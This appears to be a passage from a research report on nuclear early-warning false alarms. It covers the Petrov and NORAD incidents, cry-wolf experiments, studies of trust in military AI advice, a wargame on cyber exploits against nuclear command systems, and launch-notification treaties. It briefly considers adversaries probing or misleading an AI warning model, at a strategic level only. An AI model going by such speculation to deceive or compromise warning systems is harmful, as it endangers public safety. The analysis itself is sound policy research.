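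The episode is the closest American equivalent of Yeltsin's suspicion in 1995 that somebody was testing Russia. Officials considered a hostile explanation for an event that was probably an accident. They had weeks to investigate, and there was no sign of missiles in flight. There is no public evidence that they raised the readiness of nuclear forces.

### Soviet crews and a system they distrusted

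Soviet officers had more reason than American ones to doubt their equipment, and in the best-known case that doubt helped. On the night of 26 September 1983, the computers at the satellite command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later they reported several more, which together counted as a "missile attack". The warning went automatically to the next command centre. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite images showed no missiles. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

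Podvig attributes Petrov's judgement to several beliefs. Petrov thought a sudden attack unlikely, even in such a tense year, and did not expect the United States to begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system had given false alarms before and was new, having formally entered service only nine months earlier. An investigation reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

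Petrov's distrust was useful because the alarm was false. The same beliefs would have given him reason to doubt a real warning, and an attacker who knew of them might have started with only a few missiles. Russian planners, by contrast, feared an attack that opened with a single missile. Assumptions about what an attack looks like can therefore lead a crew to dismiss one small launch and be alarmed by another.

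The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. The first alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, which received alarms fairly regularly. Podvig thinks officers there would have recognised the error without Petrov. Under Soviet procedures, they could at most have prompted the preliminary command, which was not an order to launch.

Less famous cases show similar scepticism. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling higher headquarters. The computer simulated an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A command centre called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a computer treated an American missile track that crews used for calibration as real. Neither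 alarm triggered the retaliation procedure.

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, rather than a warning of attack. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The rest recognised the mistake and ignored the order, which prevented a large and possibly visible Soviet alert. But a real order might also have come without warning, and the record does not show how these centres would have told it from a false one.

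### How far crews discounted alarms

Warning crews and their commanders discounted some alarms and acted on others, and the seriousness of the response seems to explain much of the difference. SAC's crews started their engines twice in four days because of a display that their commanders had good reason to distrust. They did so because starting engines takes little effort and bombers are slow to leave the ground. Officers were much more reluctant to involve the president or prepare for retaliation. In October 1979, the Pentagon's duty officer did not make a call that the rules required, and Petrov declined to endorse an alarm even though his equipment checks had failed to explain it.

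The number of conferences doesn't show that American crews grew tired of holding them. NORAD's published counts of evaluations of possible threats rose from 78 in 1979 to 255 in 1983, then fell to 153 in 1984. These totals depended partly on the sensors and on how many missiles the Soviet Union tested. The rules also required officers to confer whether or not they expected to find an attack, so a crew could hold every conference on time while paying less attention at each one. Laboratory experiments are better suited to measuring that kind of fatigue.

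Evidence from later years is scarce. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning system failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alert measures. This could mean that the new rules worked, that crews had become harder to alarm, or that the failures were minor. No comparable public conference counts cover recent decades, so nobody outside government can say whether newer satellites and computers have made false alarms rarer.

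Even a complete log could not show whether crews discounted alarms too much, because every alarm in these records was false or harmless. A crew that dismissed them all would have been right every time.

None of these crews worked with a machine-learning model, and such a model might not make the kinds of errors they caught. In June 1980 the screens showed conflicting information and reported missiles that had already landed. A warning model that misclassified a probe as an attack might send every command post the same plausible assessment, which would look more like the simulated attack of November 1979. Crews recognized that false alarm by checking the sensors. They could check a model's assessment the same way if they still had the raw data and time to read it, but a probe with a real missile would appear in that data too.

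Podvig thinks the technology matters less than the procedures and assumptions around it. In 1980, officers took a screen of random numbers seriously although they could see that the sensors were detecting nothing, and he suspects that a sophisticated assessment from an AI system would be harder to dismiss. The officers could also telephone NORAD and ask what it had detected. If an AI model had produced the warning, Podvig points out, the people answering the phone might not know how it had reached its conclusion.

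## Experiments and wargames on false alarms and compromised command systems

Because experimenters choose which alarms are true, they can test whether people who dismiss false alarms also dismiss real ones, which the records of warning centres cannot show. Psychologists have tested this with electric shocks, hard-to-read gauges and icy roads. Other researchers have asked soldiers and civilians to accept or reject an algorithm's advice, and one team ran a wargame in which an enemy might be able to disable the players' nuclear command system. None of the participants was in a warning centre or expected a missile. The studies are therefore better evidence of the direction in which a false alarm or suspected intrusion changes people's behaviour than of how much it would change a trained crew's.

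### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described some of the earliest experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers in stages that an electric shock was coming. If he cancelled the shock and later repeated the threat, they tended to be less afraid the second time. In some experiments the volunteers also had three minutes in which they could act to protect themselves, but most of those who acted did so straight after the first warning.

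Breznitz then looked for ways to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on action. The difference matters in a warning centre, where written instructions can keep people acting on alarms they no longer believe. Such instructions are why American bomber crews started their engines twice in four days in June 1980.

Most people seem to ration their responses to alarms when they are free to ignore them. Bliss studied the cry-wolf effect in a 1993 doctoral dissertation and, with Richard Gilson and John Deaton, in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so if half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. The others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

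Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, and missing a true one does ten times as much harm as responding to a false one. The best policy is to respond every time, but a person who matches would respond to only a quarter of alarms and so miss three-quarters of the real emergencies. In missile warning, where a true alarm may never have occurred, matching would mean ignoring almost every alarm. American rules guarded against this by requiring officers to confer about every ambiguous signal.

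Hesitation is a milder form of the same problem. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley measured it in 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for signs of a system failure. Some students had an alarm, and the experimenters told them in advance what kind of mistakes it would make. Over 80 trials, half of which contained a failure, the four groups performed as follows.

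| Alarm | Errors it made | Time to report a failure after a true alarm | Accuracy in telling failures from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.91 seconds on the equivalent trials | 3.03 |
| Perfect | None | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms, no misses | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses, no false alarms | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

The measure d′ is zero for someone who is guessing and rises with accuracy. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took about four times as long to respond to a real failure as students with a perfect alarm. They were also slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. But they eventually agreed with 93% of true alarms, and most of the delay apparently came from checking the gauge before responding.

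False alarms also changed what the students did when the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Instead they followed the moving target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may stop trusting the whole system, without distinguishing between false alarms and missed failures. If warning crews react in the same way, a series of probes could make them doubt the system when it shows no attack as well as when it reports one. In a crisis, that doubt could add to the fear that an attack was already on its way.

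A delay of about one second would hardly matter to a missile-warning crew. The finding that people check before they act is more relevant, because a check could take a crew much longer. The students could look at a gauge, while a crew might have to wait several minutes for a radar to confirm what a satellite had detected.

### Icy roads and the price of caution

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, ran a different experiment, in which the false alarms came from good advice. Students played a contractor who decides each evening whether to salt a town's roads. The study had 354 participants, according to the press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015). Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and the penalty for leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night was $5,000.

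At those prices, it pays to salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, so a contractor who follows this rule will often salt roads that do not freeze. Schelling's threshold for responding to a possible attack follows the same reasoning. A computer program advised some of the students. At the level the researchers treated as normal, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms.

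For another group, the program recommended salting 56 times, and 38 of those recommendations (68%) were false alarms. These students trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and ended up with less money. The researchers described the effect as moderate. The percentage of false alarms was only slightly higher for this group, but the number was almost a third higher, and the students may have reacted more to the number. If so, even a few extra probes a year could affect a crew that seldom has an alarm serious enough to remember.

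LeClerc and Joslyn found that reducing false alarms did not reliably improve decisions. A slightly lower rate made no significant difference, and very low and very high rates both led to worse decisions. A program that seldom raises a false alarm will probably also fail to recommend salting on some nights when it would be worth the money. A warning model has the same trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings.

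Telling the students the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions, and it helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. Someone who knows the chance of frost was 30% has less reason to feel misled when the night stays mild. A warning model could also display a probability, but forecasters can check theirs against thousands of past nights, while the probability of a nuclear attack depends on a base rate that nobody can measure. Officers might treat the displayed figure as much more reliable than it was.

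### Tornadoes and air traffic

Two field studies from 2009, in which people faced real danger rather than the loss of play money, reached different conclusions. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

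This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter could not assign false alarms to towns at random. They controlled for other differences between areas but may have missed some. They also counted casualties without observing how people responded to warnings. A later telephone survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. But their impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the official figures, so it is unclear how the false alarms affected them.

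The second study, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, found no harmful cry-wolf effect among professionals. Christopher Wickens, who also worked on the gauge experiment, and his colleagues examined 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers of a possible collision and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Often they had told a pilot to change course before the alert sounded.

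The difference probably comes from what people knew apart from the alarm. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously, so they had often noticed the problem before the alert. A family at home may have no way to judge a tornado warning until the storm is close. A missile-warning crew is somewhere in between, because it is well trained and can compare sensors but cannot detect a missile before they do. If a warning model combined all the data into one assessment and the crew could no longer see the separate readings, its position would be closer to the family's.

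Training, stakes and the frequency of false alarms also separate these studies from a warning centre.

| Setting | Who responded | What they could lose | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge experiment | Students with 20 practice trials | A performance bonus | 44% in the group prone to false alarms |
| Road-salting experiment | Students | Play money and a chance of a prize | 64% or 68% |
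| Air traffic alerts | Professional controllers | Other people's lives | 45% |
| Tornado warnings | The public | Their own lives | Roughly three-quarters |
| American missile warning, 1979 | Trained officers | Possibly everything | All 78 evaluations of possible threats |

The difference in the last row most limits how far the experiments apply to missile warning. Participants in the gauge experiment had a true alarm every few minutes, which reminded them that the system worked. Missile-warning crews have never had a true alarm, apart from drills and real launches that were not attacks. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens to trust when every serious alarm in a person's career turns out to be harmless. The loss of trust might be much greater than in the laboratory, or training and fear of the consequences might prevent it.

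The false alarms in these studies came from faulty equipment, bad weather or an experimenter, and none involved an enemy. The studies therefore cannot show whether a crew that suspected a rival of causing its alarms would take the next one more or less seriously. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies that being open about warnings can reduce scepticism after a false alarm. However, a state that has been secretly probing its rival is unlikely to explain any false alarms it caused.

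### Accepting or rejecting a machine's judgement

If a warning model misclassified a probe as an attack, the crew could still correct it, but whether they would depends partly on two opposite tendencies. Automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, would make it more likely that the model's error spreads up the chain of command. Algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it, would lead a crew to discount a correct alarm.

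Operators have contributed to deaths both by deferring to automated systems and by rejecting their output. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents, partly because automated equipment had failed to identify friendly aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites the accidents as a case of operators defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

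Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, for an experiment. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a second opinion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

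Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. They were most likely to do so for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more likely to do so for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. People who had got every practice question wrong changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for people who had got them all right.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on its advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people who knew least about AI and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, a crew that had taken a short course on its warning model might trust it too much. But changing an answer is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because half the advice was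 presumably right, and someone who is bad at recognising aircraft may be wise to defer.

Kahn and colleagues dealt with this by separating good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Of all these rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, they estimate, after adjusting for differences between the groups, that cadets followed its advice 8% of the time and civilians 18%.

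Military training may explain the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than chance. Adjusting for these scores did not remove the gap, but the researchers could not adjust for the date. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole, though he thought it showed what training could achieve.

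Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This result is harder to accept, because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting advice, and their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with that answer, leaving nothing to reject. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 45% of rounds, about 1,580 rounds should have included AI advice, and the analysis covers 1,592. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own judgement.

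Better evidence of aversion to AI comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI system that the military uses to choose targets. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI, especially if the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm.

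Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that giving participants more detail about the information behind a recommendation removed the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limits, including that the participants knew researchers were watching. A reader of Schneier's blog contrasted the result with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds.

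Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the example shows a different danger, which is that an organisation can order its staff to act on a machine's output whether or not they trust it, as Strategic Air Command did in 1980. An experiment on individual attitudes would not reveal this.

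Some people may also pay little attention to an AI system. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which participants made decisions about using lethal force in realistic simulations, and the AI's input made no detectable difference to their decisions. The researchers questioned the common assumption that people will always give some weight to a machine's data.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Identifying an aircraft in seconds is a perceptual task, and people who struggle with it have good reason to accept help. Approving a strike that may kill civilians is a moral decision, for which many people want a human source. Reporting a missile attack involves both. A crew might readily accept a model's assessment that an object is a missile but resist its assessment that a nuclear war has begun. This resistance would protect against some misreadings, since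 a probe is most likely to cause errors in the second assessment, but it would also slow the response to a real attack.

None of the three experiments with military participants or aircraft tested people who used the same system for months, so none can show how trust changes after repeated errors. The experiments also involved no nuclear threat and no adversary trying to deceive the algorithm. An officer who suspected that a rival had tampered with a warning model would have a specific reason to distrust it, beyond any general preference for human advice.

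### When the command system may be compromised

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied that kind of suspicion at the level of national leaders. Between 2018 and 2020 they ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges, a nuclear weapons laboratory and online. About 71% of the players were American, more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and about 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

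Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country with a rival of equal strength. In the first scenario, the rival stirs up an uprising in a disputed border region and declares the region its own. In the second, which 97 teams played, the rival invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a plan and chose actions from a list. They made one set of decisions for each scenario, and no opposing team responded.

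The researchers randomly gave each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with a vulnerability learned from intelligence reports that the rival had the same ability against them.

| Team's position | Raised nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Launched a nuclear attack, second scenario |
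|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams raised their nuclear alert level, including almost 90% of those with an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. The side with the advantage took the greater risks in the game, which is the reverse of what many theorists expected. A state that may soon lose the ability to launch has an apparent reason to strike while it can.

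The percentages for nuclear attacks correspond to about eight teams, all with an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the half of teams that had one would be about 0.4%, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. The difference in alert levels in the first scenario is weaker evidence, because with around 30 teams in each group, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

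The exploit seems to have encouraged teams to try to disarm the rival. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack the rival's nuclear forces or the systems that controlled them. All but four of these plans included a cyberattack on the nuclear command system, and 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability, even though the researchers had described both in almost the same cautious words. Some teams planned to repair the vulnerability, although the instructions said it was unclear how to do so.

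On teams with only a vulnerability, about 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work, so the restraint may have come partly from the game defining the vulnerability as a threat to the ability to launch. In contrast, a government that feared for its warning system would still have working missiles but might not know when to fire them.

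More dangerously, some teams responded to the vulnerability by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by planning to automate the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams did this. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such an order, a local commander who mistook foreign espionage in the network for an attack could start a nuclear war without consulting anyone.

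Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is a greater danger to stability than the temptation to delegate or automate in response to a vulnerability. They recommend building command networks with more redundant connections, so that an attacker can never be sure of disabling them. In their game, uncertainty about their own weapons led players to show restraint, and the researchers hope it would also restrain an attacker.

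The game differed from a real warning centre in several ways. The players were in no danger, and most had never held the offices they were playing. They faced no alarms, true or false, so the game could not test how people misread a particular signal. They also had reliable information that a vulnerability existed, whereas a real government might find only traces of an intruder and argue about what they meant. The exploit was deliberately extreme, and Schneider and colleagues think a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the target had a highly centralised system with few backups. Because no rival responded, the game also could not test whether one side's preparations would have frightened the other into making its own.

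Still, three hours of discussion in a group probably produce more considered choices than a short survey does. When asked about the facts of the scenario, 97.5% of players of the online version answered correctly, compared with 73% of people who had read the same material in a survey.

The game gives reason to worry about how peacetime probing affects the state doing it, as well as the target. A state that believed it could make a rival's warning model miss an attack would have something like the game's exploit. It might then plan more aggressively in a crisis, even if the target had never noticed the probe. It could easily be overconfident, since the rival might have retrained the model. Fear that its knowledge would soon be out of date could also lead it to act early. Players could choose a similar fear as their reason for using the exploit, though they more often said they wanted to limit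 the rival's ability to launch a nuclear attack.

Some teams were willing to automate a nuclear launch, while the Israeli personnel distrusted an AI system that recommended much smaller strikes. The alternatives each group had may explain the difference. The Israelis could refuse to approve a strike if they doubted the system, but the players feared that an enemy would cut off their human chain of command and saw automation as the only way to keep a deterrent. People who distrust a warning model in ordinary times might therefore come to depend on it in a crisis if they believed that the officers and communication links around it were about to fail.

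## Agreements and practices that separate tests from attacks

A warning crew can more easily tell a test from an attack if the other side has announced the test in advance. Since 1971, nuclear-armed states have agreed to notify each other of certain missile launches and exercises, and in a few cases not to interfere with each other's forces. The negotiators were mostly concerned with accidents and weapons tests, so the agreements cover only some kinds of probing.

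*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the British government, traces how launch notices developed. The main agreements are listed below.

| Agreement and parties | What it covers | Notice required | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 (US, Russia) | Launches beyond national territory towards the other side; unidentified objects or interference that a warning system detects | Advance notice of launches, immediate notice of detections | Apparently in force |
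| Launch notification, 1988 (US, Russia) | All launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours | In force |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 (US, Russia) | Harmful interference, harmful lasers and accidental border crossings | An attempt to warn before using a laser; reports of interference are optional | Apparently in force |
| Strategic exercises, 1989 (US, Russia) | One exercise a year with heavy bombers | At least 14 days | In force |
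| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 (about 150 states) | Ballistic missile and space launches | Advance notice, with no minimum period | Operating, with uneven compliance |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day launch window | In force, with complaints of missed notices |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired in certain directions, and space launches | 24 hours to 30 days before, and again within 48 hours after | Extended to December 2030 |

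Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed the 1971 accidents agreement and the 1989 agreement on dangerous activities as in force in January 2020. Alberque and colleagues mention no withdrawal from either since then.

### Which launches a state must announce

The 1988 agreement comes closest to forbidding a probe with a long-range missile. According to the State Department's text of the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, each side must announce the date, launch area and impact area of every launch of such a missile. An unannounced launch would be a breach whatever its purpose, even if the missile stayed over the launching country's territory.

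A notice still leaves a crew with some uncertainty. It is valid for four days, and a state that cancels the launch or postpones it within that time does not have to say so. For a submarine launch, the state need only name a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a sea. The agreement does not cover research rockets, shorter-range missiles or aircraft. It would not have applied to the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which was not a strategic missile and came from a country outside the agreement.

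The notices travel between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff contact each other every two hours to test the line and sometimes send messages unrelated to any treaty. A government could use the line to ask about a strange event, but the founders did not intend the centres to manage crises, and an exchange might take longer than a missile's flight.

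Russia has also given a launch notice before a real attack. In November 2024 it notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice was presumably meant to tell the Americans that they were not the target.

China and Russia have a looser agreement. Russia wanted it because China fires most of its long-range test missiles north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The agreement therefore covers launches in the directions that worry the other side. This made more sense when missiles had shorter ranges, but in 2021 China tested a system that could reach Russia even if launched in the opposite direction. The agreement also lets each side make two launches a year without advance notice. An unannounced missile launch towards the other country could therefore be legal, although the launching state apparently still has to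 report it afterwards.

India and Pakistan's agreement to notify each other of missile tests also limits where the missiles can go. They may not cross the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, fly within 40 kilometres of either, or land within 75 kilometres. These limits help because a crew can check them on radar without knowing what the other side intends. But the agreement leaves out cruise missiles and most submarine launches. It also allows several launches in one window, which Alberque and colleagues think could deepen fears of a surprise attack under cover of a test.

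Subscribers to the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct announce the general type of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, partly because, it said, the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who complies today.

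### Interference with warning systems

The 1971 agreement deals most directly with warning systems. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its system detects unidentified objects or if it finds signs of interference with the system, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. Because this duty falls on the state that detects the interference, complying after a probe would reveal that it had noticed, which may be what the other side wanted to learn. The state would therefore have a reason to keep quiet, at least until silence seemed more dangerous than disclosing the detection.

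The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities forbids interference with command networks only in narrow circumstances. The ban applies in peacetime, when the two sides' forces are "in proximity" to each other, and only if the interference could harm people or damage equipment (*Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). The agreement defines interference as hampering, interrupting or limiting the transmission of signals and information. An intruder on another continent who quietly copied files from a warning centre would probably not break it.

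The agreement also does not cover satellites, because it defines equipment as ships, aircraft and ground hardware, and excludes spacecraft. It would therefore not apply to aiming a laser at a warning satellite, which American officials suspected had happened in 1975. The agreement does require military personnel to use "great caution and prudence" near the other side's territory. That requirement might have discouraged flights like those of 1981, which predate the agreement, but it does not ban them.

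Even a clear ban may not stop simulated attacks. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea forbids them against the other side's ships, yet Soviet bombers rehearsed a missile attack on two American carriers in 1982. The agreement survived, and the two navies have met almost every year to review it. These meetings give officers a regular chance to complain about such behaviour before it leads to a crisis.

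The negotiators of these older agreements were not thinking about computer intrusions. In 2013 the United States and Russia decided to exchange information on cyber incidents through the risk reduction centres to avoid misunderstandings. They suspended this cooperation after the crisis in Ukraine began.

### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had provided for 18 inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and launch notifications, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally.

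Many of the exchanges under New START had stopped before the treaty expired, so its expiry changed less for warning crews than it otherwise would have. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia stopped sharing data, notifications and telemetry (the measurements that a missile transmits in flight) in 2023, and that the United States followed.

The 1988 agreement on launch notices and the 1989 agreement on exercise notices do not depend on New START, and both have outlasted it. Neither side has accused the other of stopping, and Alberque and colleagues infer from this that both still comply. That is fairly weak evidence, since most information about compliance is confidential. Russia did say in 2023 that it was still sending launch notices.

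New START also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other side used to check compliance. Warning satellites can observe missile tests, so the ban arguably protected them. The loss of that ban matters for probing because the 1989 agreement on dangerous activities does not cover satellites.

### The joint warning centre

The United States and Russia once planned to do much more than announce their launches. The alarm over the Norwegian rocket had strengthened the case for sharing data from their warning systems, and in September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to do so. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. It would have been staffed around the clock by 16 Americans and 19 Russians, with 62 more Russians in support.

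Each side would have reported the launches its own system detected. The reports on missiles would have given the time and place of launch, the general type of missile, its direction, and when and where it would land. The centre would have started with American and Russian long-range missiles, then added shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries.

The plan stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration gave priority to missile defence. The two sides also failed to agree on funding, tax and legal liability. Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on launch notices while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks continued under President Obama but made little progress, and the governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

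The centre would have offered data from a second set of sensors when a launch was ambiguous. In 1995, American satellites could probably have shown that the Norwegian rocket came from an island with a research range and not from a submarine, which Russia's satellites could not show. Russian officers could have compared this data with their radar track.

The data would have come from the country the Russians suspected. An American officer would call a launch harmless whether or not it was the start of an attack, so the reassurance alone should not change how likely the Russians thought an attack was. Details they could check independently would have been more useful.

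The centre would have been least useful against a deliberate American probe. The Americans could have reported their missile and lost the surprise, or kept quiet and let Russian radars expose the breach. But regular reports would have shown each side what the other's warning system could detect, and how accurately, which is some of the information a probing state wants. Sharing it might have removed a reason to probe, though it could equally have made both militaries nervous about joining.

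### Announcing exercises

The rules for exercises require little disclosure. The 1989 *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (text from the Department of Defense) requires each side to announce the start of one exercise a year. Neither side has to describe the scenario or say when the exercise will end, and a state that holds several can choose which one to announce. The agreement would probably not have covered Able Archer 83, which was a NATO headquarters exercise.

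American officials had discussed simpler measures after that exercise. For the next six months, Perroots suggested moving it away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, according to his memorandum in *Editorial Note*. The holiday had helped hide the halt in Soviet flights, and Perroots thought the overlap caused "a warning problem that can never be solved". Changing the date would have taken little effort and needed no treaty. But it would mainly have helped the Americans interpret the Soviet reaction, and Soviet officers would still have had to decide whether it was only an exercise.

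By the spring of 1984, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow about future nuclear exercises. The National Security Archive bases this on a heavily censored memorandum that Herbert Meyer, vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, circulated among CIA leaders in March. General Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defence secretary, raised a similar concern about another exercise, Night Train 84. He wrote that a worldwide nuclear exercise could show strength of purpose, but "it could be perceived as showing an intent for use of nuclear weapons".

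Powell's memo shows why a government might hesitate to remove all doubt about an exercise. If the exercise is partly a signal of resolve, some of its effect may depend on making the rival uneasy. But an exercise still trains its own side's staff when the rival knows about it, so a government usually loses little by announcing one. The announcement may not fully reassure the rival, because an attacker could announce an exercise as cover.

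### When notice is missing

A probing state would have to act without advance notice, since notice would spoil the surprise. But an unannounced launch becomes more alarming the more reliably states announce their harmless ones.

The earlier example of Bayes' rule, in which harmless causes set off the alarm in one window out of 10,000, shows the size of the effect. Suppose all of those causes are launches, and notices let the crew set aside 99 out of every 100. The chance that a remaining alarm is an attack then rises as follows:

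| Period | Without notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 9% |
| Crisis | 91% | 99.9% |

The higher figures are correct as long as nobody is probing, because notices now cover most innocent launches. If a rival then launched a missile as a probe, the crew would be just as suspicious of it.

Whether notices make a mistaken launch more or less likely depends on how sure of an attack a leader must be before firing. In a million crisis windows, notices cut the number of unexplained harmless alarms from about 100 to one. A leader who would fire at a 50% chance of attack would then have far fewer opportunities to make a mistake. A leader who waits for 95% would have held back from all 100 alarms but might fire at the one that remains, because an unexplained alarm is now more likely to be an attack. For that leader, notices could add a small risk unless they also discouraged probing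 or came with a fast way to ask about a missing notice.

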